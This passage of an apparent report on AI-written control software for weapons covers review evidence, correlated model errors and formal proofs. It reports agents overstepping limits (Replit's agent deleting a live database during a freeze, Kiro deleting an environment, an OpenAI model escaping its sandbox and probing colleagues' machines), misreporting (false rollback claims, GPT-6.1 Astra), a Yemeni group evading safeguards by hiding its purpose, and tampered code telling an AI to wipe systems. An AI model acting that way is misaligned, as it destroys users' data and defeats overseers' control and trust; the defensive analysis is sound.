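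Reviewers may also defer to an AI's review of the code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some starting from an AI-generated review. Those who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. At a company where an AI system reviews 84 per cent of changes, human reviewers may therefore add less protection than they would if they worked independently.

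### Dahlgren's 70 per cent

The Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, which develops weapons systems for the US Navy, lets its developers use OpenAI models on an internal system that keeps weapons data off the public internet. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at Dahlgren, claims that teams reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. He says developers have the final say on every AI recommendation.

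If the figure is accurate, these developers do not accept whatever the AI produces. But the report does not explain whether the figure counts lines, suggestions or complete changes, what kind of software the code was for, or why the teams rejected it. A developer may reject working code because it is clumsy or a second suggestion is better. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers kept 52 per cent of AI suggestions, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

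The rejection rate also doesn't show how safe the accepted code is. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 changes, 100 of them with a serious fault, and the reviewers reject 700, or 70 per cent. If they reject at random, about 30 of the 300 accepted changes will be faulty, the same 10 per cent as before review. If they instead catch 90 of the 100 faulty changes, only 10 of the 300 will be faulty, or about 3 per cent.

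Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office, told the same conference that he liked rejection rate as a metric because accepting everything would lead to ugly code. A rate near zero would be a warning sign. But if managers set a target for rejections, reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless changes. Dahlgren would learn more by counting the faults later found in accepted code.

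Kurt Jarvis, the chief technology officer of the Air Force Sustainment Center's software directorate, said his teams had kept their quality checks and were running them faster and more often. That can work for automated tests, which need only more computers, but if a person has to read each change, doubling the number of changes doubles the hours of reading.

### Whether better review practices are enough

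Human review looks weak on this evidence. Reviewers miss many faults, comment less as the work grows and may get used to approving an agent's code. Defenders of review can reply that these problems come from poor organisation, and that small code changes, named reviewers and checklists would correct them. Some of these remedies have better evidence than others.

Small changes make careful reading possible. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need about 18 minutes for the median change at the company that He and colleagues studied. Yet nearly a third of the company's changes received no human review, so small size alone did not ensure that people read them. Reviewers also need time to search the surrounding program, because a short edit like the Patriot correction can have effects far from the changed lines.

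Naming a responsible reviewer may help, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Hiding the author's rank may be just as useful, because the engineers in the Microsoft experiment rated identical code as better written and more secure when it was attributed to a principal engineer rather than a junior one.

The case for checklists is weaker. Braz and colleagues found that instructing participants to look for security problems improved detection, but adding a security checklist did not significantly improve it further, even when every item was relevant to the code. For control software, a programme could ask one reviewer to find everything that depends on a filter's delay and another to check the units and the largest values.

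Reviewers also need to know what the code is for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that practitioners complain that AI-written code arrives without a design rationale and that they have nobody to ask for one. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt shown with the labelled code as background or as a requirement to check against. An agent's explanation is less reliable. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 12 participants trusted code from Google's Gemini because Gemini had explained it well, but a wrong program can also come with a persuasive explanation. Reviewers of control software should therefore get the requirement first and read the agent's explanation only after forming their own view.

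A programme could also test its reviewers by planting known faults in some changes, as these experiments did, and removing those faults before release. If reviewers found 12 of 20, managers would have a rough detection rate for faults of that kind, which they cannot get from a count of approvals.

These measures take time, so a programme has to decide where to use them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of which code people no longer read. MIL-STD-882E already ranks software by how dangerous its failure would be, which gives weapons programmes a starting point. If an autopilot has 20,000 lines and reviewers read 100 lines an hour for four hours a day, three reviewers could each read a weekly change of 400 lines in a day and spend the rest of the week searching for its effects elsewhere. If an agent rewrote the whole autopilot,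 each reviewer would need ten weeks to read it.

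## A rocket programme in Yemen that used AI to write and review its code

When agents write code faster than people can read it, a programme can have another AI system review it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen had used Anthropic's Claude both to write control software and to review it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance and control code. It ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to do research, and one to review the new code.

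Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group got others through by hiding the software's purpose and splitting the work across separate sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service, and it doesn't say why the test failed. The cause may have had nothing to do with the software, so the test doesn't show whether the AI reviewer had missed a fault.

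Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It could see what the group did with Claude but says it had only a limited view of the rest of the programme. It banned the accounts it linked to the group, shared information with public and private partners, and has since introduced new filters for weapons-related requests. But the group had already built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so the ban may not have stopped its work.

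Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed any of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* relies on the company's account, and Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, quotes the report without adding evidence. Anthropic did not name the group. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* infers from the details that it was the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Governments and United Nations panels have usually exposed such programmes by examining recovered hardware, but no such evidence seems to be public in this case.

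### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose an AI reviewer misses one fault in ten. Adding another reviewer with the same record might seem to cut the misses to one in a hundred, but this depends on how their misses are related:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

unrelated misses: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

B misses half of what A missed: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

B misses everything A missed: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

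If B misses everything that A missed, B adds nothing. This is a common-mode failure among the checkers, like the one in Ariane 5, whose backup unit didn't help because it ran the same software as the main unit.

Two reviewers can miss the same faults even if they never communicate. Suppose a large program has 1,000 faults, of which 900 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each reviewer misses 2 per cent of the easy faults and 82 per cent of the hard ones, which makes 18 + 82 = 100 misses, or one in ten. Working separately, they will both miss about 68 faults, nearly all of them hard, compared with the 10 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates (0.1 × 0.1).

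### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Engineers faced this problem long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the machine runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, tested that assumption.

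Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimated that a million such tests corresponded to about 20 years of operation.

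Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, about ten times as many. On two of them, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all the tests version 8 failed. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once in the million tests. Comparing their outputs would have exposed version 8's faults only where the two wrong answers differed.

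The shared faults came from misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of 1 degree is 0.99985, so a comparison with limited precision can confuse a small angle with zero. Other programmers forgot one of the two possible cases when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. About half the faults involved more than one program. The most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others.

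Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment has clear limits. The programmers were students, they all worked on the same problem, and no program was longer than 1,004 lines. A program also failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the launch decision. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

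### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors in a million further tests.

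Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess is smaller than in the original experiment, but most of the expected 115 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times. Among the Pascal programs alone, joint failures were 155 times as common as expected.

Most of the shared failures involved one geometry problem, which was deciding whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the agent system often made no difference. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

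Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, because it removed errors that only one program made. The average single program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. But the groups that failed at all failed about 416 tests on average, so nearly all of them probably contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which voting could not remove.

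The same pattern appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even if they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may reflect mistakes in the answer key, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

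Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that reviews code could likewise accept a wrong assumption that it would have made too.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 models had written for 224 competition problems. On average, 66 per cent of program pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, the figure rose to 72 per cent. This is a concern for control software, because Ariane 5 was destroyed after its software failed to handle an unusually large number.

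Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement expected if their failures had been unrelated, but only 24 per cent when the same model wrote all five. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Their models were mostly small or old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But on both the launch-decision specification and these problems, different models often went wrong in the same places.

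### How much AI reviewers catch

Reviewing a program is a different task from writing one, so a model may notice a mistake in review that it would have made itself. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program without being able to run the code.

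| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work, and GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse. The best pairing scored slightly below Claude working alone. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

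Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may again have come from a more able reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song could not verify where some of the same-model records came from, and excluded one run for that reason.

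AI reviewers did much worse when the code was based on a false assumption. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, review programs with this flaw and correct programs written for the same requests. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the flawed programs. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct programs. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for flawed programs than for correct ones.

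The reviewers might have done better with more information about the software, but reviewers of real changes often lack that information too. In control code, a false assumption can do as much damage as one did on Ariane 5.

### What an AI reviewer can add and what it cannot replace

An AI reviewer is worth having as an extra check. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a review by Claude added about 25 cents to the cost of each program written by GPT-5.5, and fixed five times as many programs as it broke. On current evidence, a programme should choose a reviewer that is a different model from the one that wrote the code and at least as capable, and rerun the tests on anything the reviewer changes.

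The programme should not multiply the reviewers' miss rates unless it has measured how often they miss the same faults. It could measure this by planting known faults in the code, as is done with human reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 200 planted faults and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 2 of the same faults. If both miss the same 12, the second reviewer has caught only 8 of the 20 that the first missed. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

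Measurement also can't support claims of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the rates life-critical systems need. If a missile programme runs three AI-written autopilots, takes a vote among them, and counts them as independent safeguards to get a less demanding index under MIL-STD-882E, one shared mistake could still defeat all three.

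AI reviewers, however many are used, cannot replace a complete specification or a simulation on the real flight computer. Such a simulation could show an autopilot becoming unstable even if every reader of the code had missed the reason. Human reviewers miss many faults too, but a programme still needs engineers who know what the missile has to do and an official who is accountable for the remaining risk.

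The group in Yemen may have weakened its code review by hiding the software's purpose from Claude. A reviewer that doesn't know the code is for a rocket can find a wrong variable, but it has little basis for judging whether the code suits a rocket.

No rule requires such a group to review its code. American contractors follow MIL-STD-882E because their contracts require it, and aircraft makers follow DO-178C because they need certification. Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development, but a ban on using Claude doesn't require anyone to check code written before the ban or with another model. The group can decide how much to test before firing a rocket, and people under the flight path bear part of the risk.

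## Coding agents that changed live systems without permission

A reviewer can stop a bad change only if the change has to wait for the review. Several companies have found that a coding agent with enough access can alter a live system before anyone reads the edit, even after its user told it not to. None of these incidents involved a weapon, but they show which kinds of restriction an agent can ignore.

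### The Replit database

Replit is a service on which people build programs by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app for SaaStr's members. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 18 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and misreporting a test. The agent then deleted his production database, which held the live data.

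The agent did this during what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It said the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. The company had also warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code.

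The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that a rollback also restores the database. SaaStr accused the agent of concealment, but also reported that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so its answer may have been a bad guess. Lemkin nearly gave up on recoverable data because he relied on the agent that had deleted it.

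Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and changed the product, which supports the main points of Lemkin's account. The agent's confessions are weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an error whatever its real cause.

On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of his posting about the problem. He concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service. He was right about Replit at the time, because his freeze was only a message to the agent, which still had full rights to the database. Development and production also shared a database, so every test the agent ran used live data.

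Within 72 hours Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as initially a beta feature. Replit now documents that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. The company also added a mode in which the agent plans without making edits, although SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

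The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. When the owner publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes the agent made to the database's structure in development, which can include deleting a column that holds live data. Replit flags such changes, offers a trial on a copy and waits for the owner's approval, so the protection depends on the owner reading the warning.

### Amazon and Kiro

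Amazon has much more experience running live systems than Lemkin had. The Financial Times reported that a system used by customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of 39 regions. No customer inquired about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage, but Amazon denied that it had affected AWS.

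The Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder reports that, by their account, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

These accounts are largely compatible. The access settings explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as a repair. An engineer with the same rights might have made the same choice, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If Amazon's explanation is right, the remedy is to restrict the agent's access,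 regardless of why it chose deletion.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The agents at Replit and Amazon used access they already had. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that got past a restriction. OpenAI had built the model to work unsupervised for very long periods and was using it internally.

In one evaluation, the model had to work out how to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox, an isolated environment, should have blocked the submission, but the model got out after about an hour. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same obstacle.

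OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

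When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions but still missed a few that OpenAI judged minor. In one of these, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to enter other employees' machines. The monitor missed this, but the attempt failed, presumably because the model's access was limited.

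### GPT-6.1 Astra

Training can make models much better at staying within their instructions, but the improvement may not carry over to the next version. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a test of whether models would exceed their authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

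Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A programmer wants an agent to keep working when a test fails but to stop when the server denies it permission.

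OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then it had briefly paused training its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Instructions and access rights

An agent told "Do not touch the live database" has to remember that instruction, interpret it and give it priority over other goals. Access rights limit what the agent can do regardless of what it remembers or decides. If its account has no right to write to the live database, the database rejects any write command.

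Even a very obedient agent will eventually break an instruction if it works for long enough. Suppose an agent respects a freeze in 99.9 per cent of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 tasks is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

As with software failures, a short run of passes can't rule out such rates. After 100 test cases without a violation, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. A programme would also have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, whereas a correctly set access right applies to every version.

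Access rights can fail because somebody sets them too broadly, as at Amazon, or because the barrier enforcing them has a flaw, as at OpenAI. They also don't stop an agent from making a bad edit to code it is allowed to change. For example, an agent with the right to change a missile's seeker filter can make the autopilot unstable with that change.

### Who can merge, sign and load

A weapons programme can apply access rights at three points between an agent's edit and the weapon.

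| Right | What the agent can have | What a person should do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the main branch | Its own copy of the code, to edit and test | Review and merge the change | The reviewer misses a fault |
| Use the signing key | Nothing | Sign the release after the tests and hazard records are complete | The signed software contains a fault, or someone steals the key |
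| Load software onto the weapon | Simulators | Install the signed release and check its version | The crew installs the wrong signed version |

The main branch is the official version of the code. The server that stores it can block any change that lacks approval from an engineer other than the one who requested it. For this to work, the agent needs its own account, because an agent running under an engineer's account, as Amazon's tools reportedly did, may be able to approve its own changes. With a separate account, the server also records which edits the agent made. The agent should not have permission to change the approval rules or the scripts that build the software.

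The secret signing key protects the finished software. A signing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses the key to produce a signature from it. The weapon's computer has a matching public key, which it uses to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If anyone changes a single bit afterwards, the check fails and the computer should refuse to run the software. The weapon programme can keep the secret key in a device that is disconnected from the agent's network and takes two people to operate.

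A signature shows who approved the file, but not that the code is correct. It adds little protection if a server automatically signs everything that reaches the main branch, because anyone who can get code merged can also get it signed.

Loading is the last point at which someone can keep a bad release off a weapon. Letting an agent both edit and deploy software, the most autonomous arrangement, removes that chance. Requiring a technician to load software by cable at each launcher prevents a mistaken release from reaching every launcher at once, but it also delays corrections. At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late. A programme that needs faster updates could send signed software over a secure network and still require the crew to accept it, which should take minutes. The agent could do all its editing and simulation before loading, so these limits need not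 slow the coding.

### When someone tampers with the tool

Amazon also had an incident in which an outsider added malicious code to the source of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the outsider used an access token, a credential for automated systems, that had overly broad permissions. The code went automatically into a public release in July 2025, but a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and issued a clean version.

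*Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) reports that the code instructed the AI to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. According to Sandelin, who leads AI work at a NATO agency's command and control centre, the bad version was available for two days. The extension had over 964,000 installations, though not all of them necessarily received the bad version.

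If AWS had automatically signed that release, the signature would have been valid. On a weapons programme, a person who compared a release with the list of approved changes before signing it could notice code that nobody had requested.

Safety instructions are useless once a tool is compromised, because the attacker can replace them. Restricting its access still limits the damage, since a tool that cannot reach the signing key or the launcher cannot misuse either. It can still propose a subtly faulty edit, so the programme also needs its reviews and tests. The AI Now Institute advises against using agents at all in national security and critical infrastructure, because models cannot reliably distinguish safe instructions from untrusted text.

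### Would a weapons programme make these mistakes?

These incidents seem to be largely ordinary permission mistakes that a weapons programme would not make. Lemkin was building an app without a professional developer, on a service that kept test and live data together. A missile programme has a configuration control board, its developers often work on networks cut off from the internet, and its launchers are not connected to a programmer's laptop. No public account shows an agent changing a weapon's software without permission, although a military might keep such an incident secret.

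The argument is weaker for the other two cases. If the Financial Times is right, Amazon normally required a second person's approval, but the requirement did not apply when it was needed. OpenAI had built its sandbox to contain the model. An isolated network would have kept the model's results off GitHub, but it would not stop an agent inside the network from writing to the main branch if the agent's account has permission to do so.

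Agents also make mistakes in setting permissions more dangerous. An engineer may have permission to delete a test environment for years without ever doing so, because a colleague would object or because deletion seems a drastic way to fix a small fault. An agent that has learned to work around obstacles may try to delete it within an hour. Agents also take far more actions than people do, so they are more likely to run into permission mistakes that administrators have overlooked.

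A weapons programme can check an agent's permissions before the agent starts work. An engineer can use the agent's account on a copy of the system to try to merge an unapproved change, sign a file and load it onto a test computer. All three attempts should fail. The engineer should repeat them whenever someone changes the permissions or connects a new tool.

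## Proving control software correct: the Little Bird helicopter and AI-written proofs

Access rights can keep a coding agent's edit off a weapon until someone approves it, but the approver still has to judge whether the edit is correct. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and reviewers miss faults. A formal proof applies to every input the specification covers. A computer checks the proof, so engineers don't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

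DARPA has used formal verification to protect a full-sized helicopter from hackers, and AI systems can now write proofs for small programs. But a program can meet its specification and still fail in use if the specification is wrong.

### How a proof covers every input

The averaging filter for a missile's seeker makes a simple example. Suppose the filter adds up n readings, stores the total as a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and divides it by n. A programmer who wants to prove that the total always fits begins with a contract:

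precondition: n is between 1 and 32, and every reading is between −1,000 and 1,000

postcondition: the total has not overflowed, and the result is the total divided by n

The rest of the program must ensure that the precondition is true before the routine starts. The routine then guarantees that the postcondition is true when it finishes.

The routine adds the readings in a loop, so the programmer also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass:

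invariant: after i readings, the total is between −1,000 × i and 1,000 × i

Before the first reading, i and the total are both zero, so the invariant is true. Each reading changes the total by at most 1,000, so if the invariant was true before that reading, it is still true afterwards. It is therefore true at the end, so the final total is between -32,000 and 32,000, which fits.

This argument covers every possible set of 32 readings, of which there are more than 10¹⁰⁵. If an engineer raised the limit to 33 readings to smooth the output, the total could reach 33,000 and the proof would fail. A test would reveal the overflow only if the 33 readings averaged about 993 or more, or about −993 or less.

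*AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of problems for testing AI-written verified code, divides a verified program into specification, implementation and proof. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, programmers write contracts and invariants beside the code, and an automatic solver works out the remaining steps. In Lean, the programmer guides the proof with a script of commands. In all three, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a persuasive explanation that could mislead a human reviewer has no effect. The checker can still reject correct code if the proof lacks a step or the solver runs out of time.

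### The attack on the Little Bird

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether formal verification could protect vehicles from remote attacks. Its test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

The programme began by giving professional hackers, the Red Team, six weeks with the original vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team found serious weaknesses in all of them. The hackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, cut off the operator and take control. They could also have crashed the Little Bird or diverted it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel the programme used.

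seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, and that no program running on it can change another program's data without permission.

The Little Bird had one computer to fly the helicopter and a second, the mission computer, for communications and camera-based navigation. The mission software was a single large application running on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This let them split the software into isolated parts, though it did not make the software more secure by itself. They then rewrote the most important parts in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software on Linux.

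For a later attack, the Red Team received the source code, the documentation and administrator rights on the Linux part, as if it had already broken in there. After six weeks it had not escaped from that part or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from inside during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

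In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. DARPA reports that two test pilots were on board.

Six weeks without a break-in is limited evidence of security, just as a run of passed tests is limited evidence of reliability. The programme also excluded physical tampering and radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens drones relying on the HACMS approach alone.

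### What the engineers proved and what it cost

Only some of the Little Bird's software had proofs, and the proofs covered different properties.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code meets its full specification and keeps programs isolated |
| Code connecting the isolated parts | Automatically generated proofs for one type of connection |
| Mission manager, communications and cryptography | Protection from memory errors, but no proof that they do the right thing |
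| Geofence, which keeps the helicopter inside a set area | Proof that the code meets its specification |
| Network code | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Camera software and Linux | None |
| Security of the whole system | An informal argument based on the other evidence |

This mixture worked because the kernel prevented a fault in the unproved camera software from affecting the other software. A missile programme could use the same design to prevent a faulty data recorder from overwriting the autopilot's memory. The design would also make it easier to argue that the autopilot's old test results remain valid after the recorder is edited. But the proofs don't show that the autopilot is stable.

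seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Fisher and colleagues give the effort as two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct, and nine more to research and improve the tools. At 2,000 working hours a year, writing took 24 minutes per line and the proof took 2.2 hours. A 20,000-line autopilot at the same rate would need 22 person-years for the proof alone.

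Other projects have needed less effort. Fisher and colleagues report that certiKOS, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) with 2,000 lines of code, took one person-year. The cost of proving a kernel correct can also be spread over many products. seL4's developers claim that engineers can now build highly secure systems on it for less than the cost of traditional testing. That is plausible when most of the proof already exists, but each missile has its own autopilot, and somebody would have to pay for a new proof of that code.

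Old software is even harder to verify. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying, because analysts first have to work out from the code and its documents what the software was supposed to do. They recommend writing the program and its proof together. For a program like the Patriot's, with perhaps a million lines of assembly language, that would mean rewriting it from scratch.

Later projects have also applied seL4 outside the autopilot. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 into mission software that communicates with an aircraft's autopilot, which runs on separate hardware.

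### AI-written proofs

The main reason to involve AI is that proofs take so much work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on vericoding, which means writing code from a formal specification along with a proof that the code meets it. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

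| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,300 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

The Verus result is probably the most relevant to control software, because a Verus proof about Rust's number types must show that each result fits within its type's range. The engineers of Ariane 5 left out this kind of check for the horizontal bias. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so they don't need it. Bursuc and colleagues think the extra work partly explains the lower Verus score, along with the smaller number of Verus programs for models to learn from.

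These models are now more than a year old, and progress before that was fast. On a separate set of 782 Dafny programs that needed only the proof, the best single model's score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later. But the vericoding tasks usually needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and most involved a single function. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite another benchmark in which success fell by 92 per cent when a proof had to combine several functions. Researchers have begun to use more realistic tasks, such as Dalek Bench, one of the benchmarks in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), in which the model has to complete or repair proofs inside an existing project.

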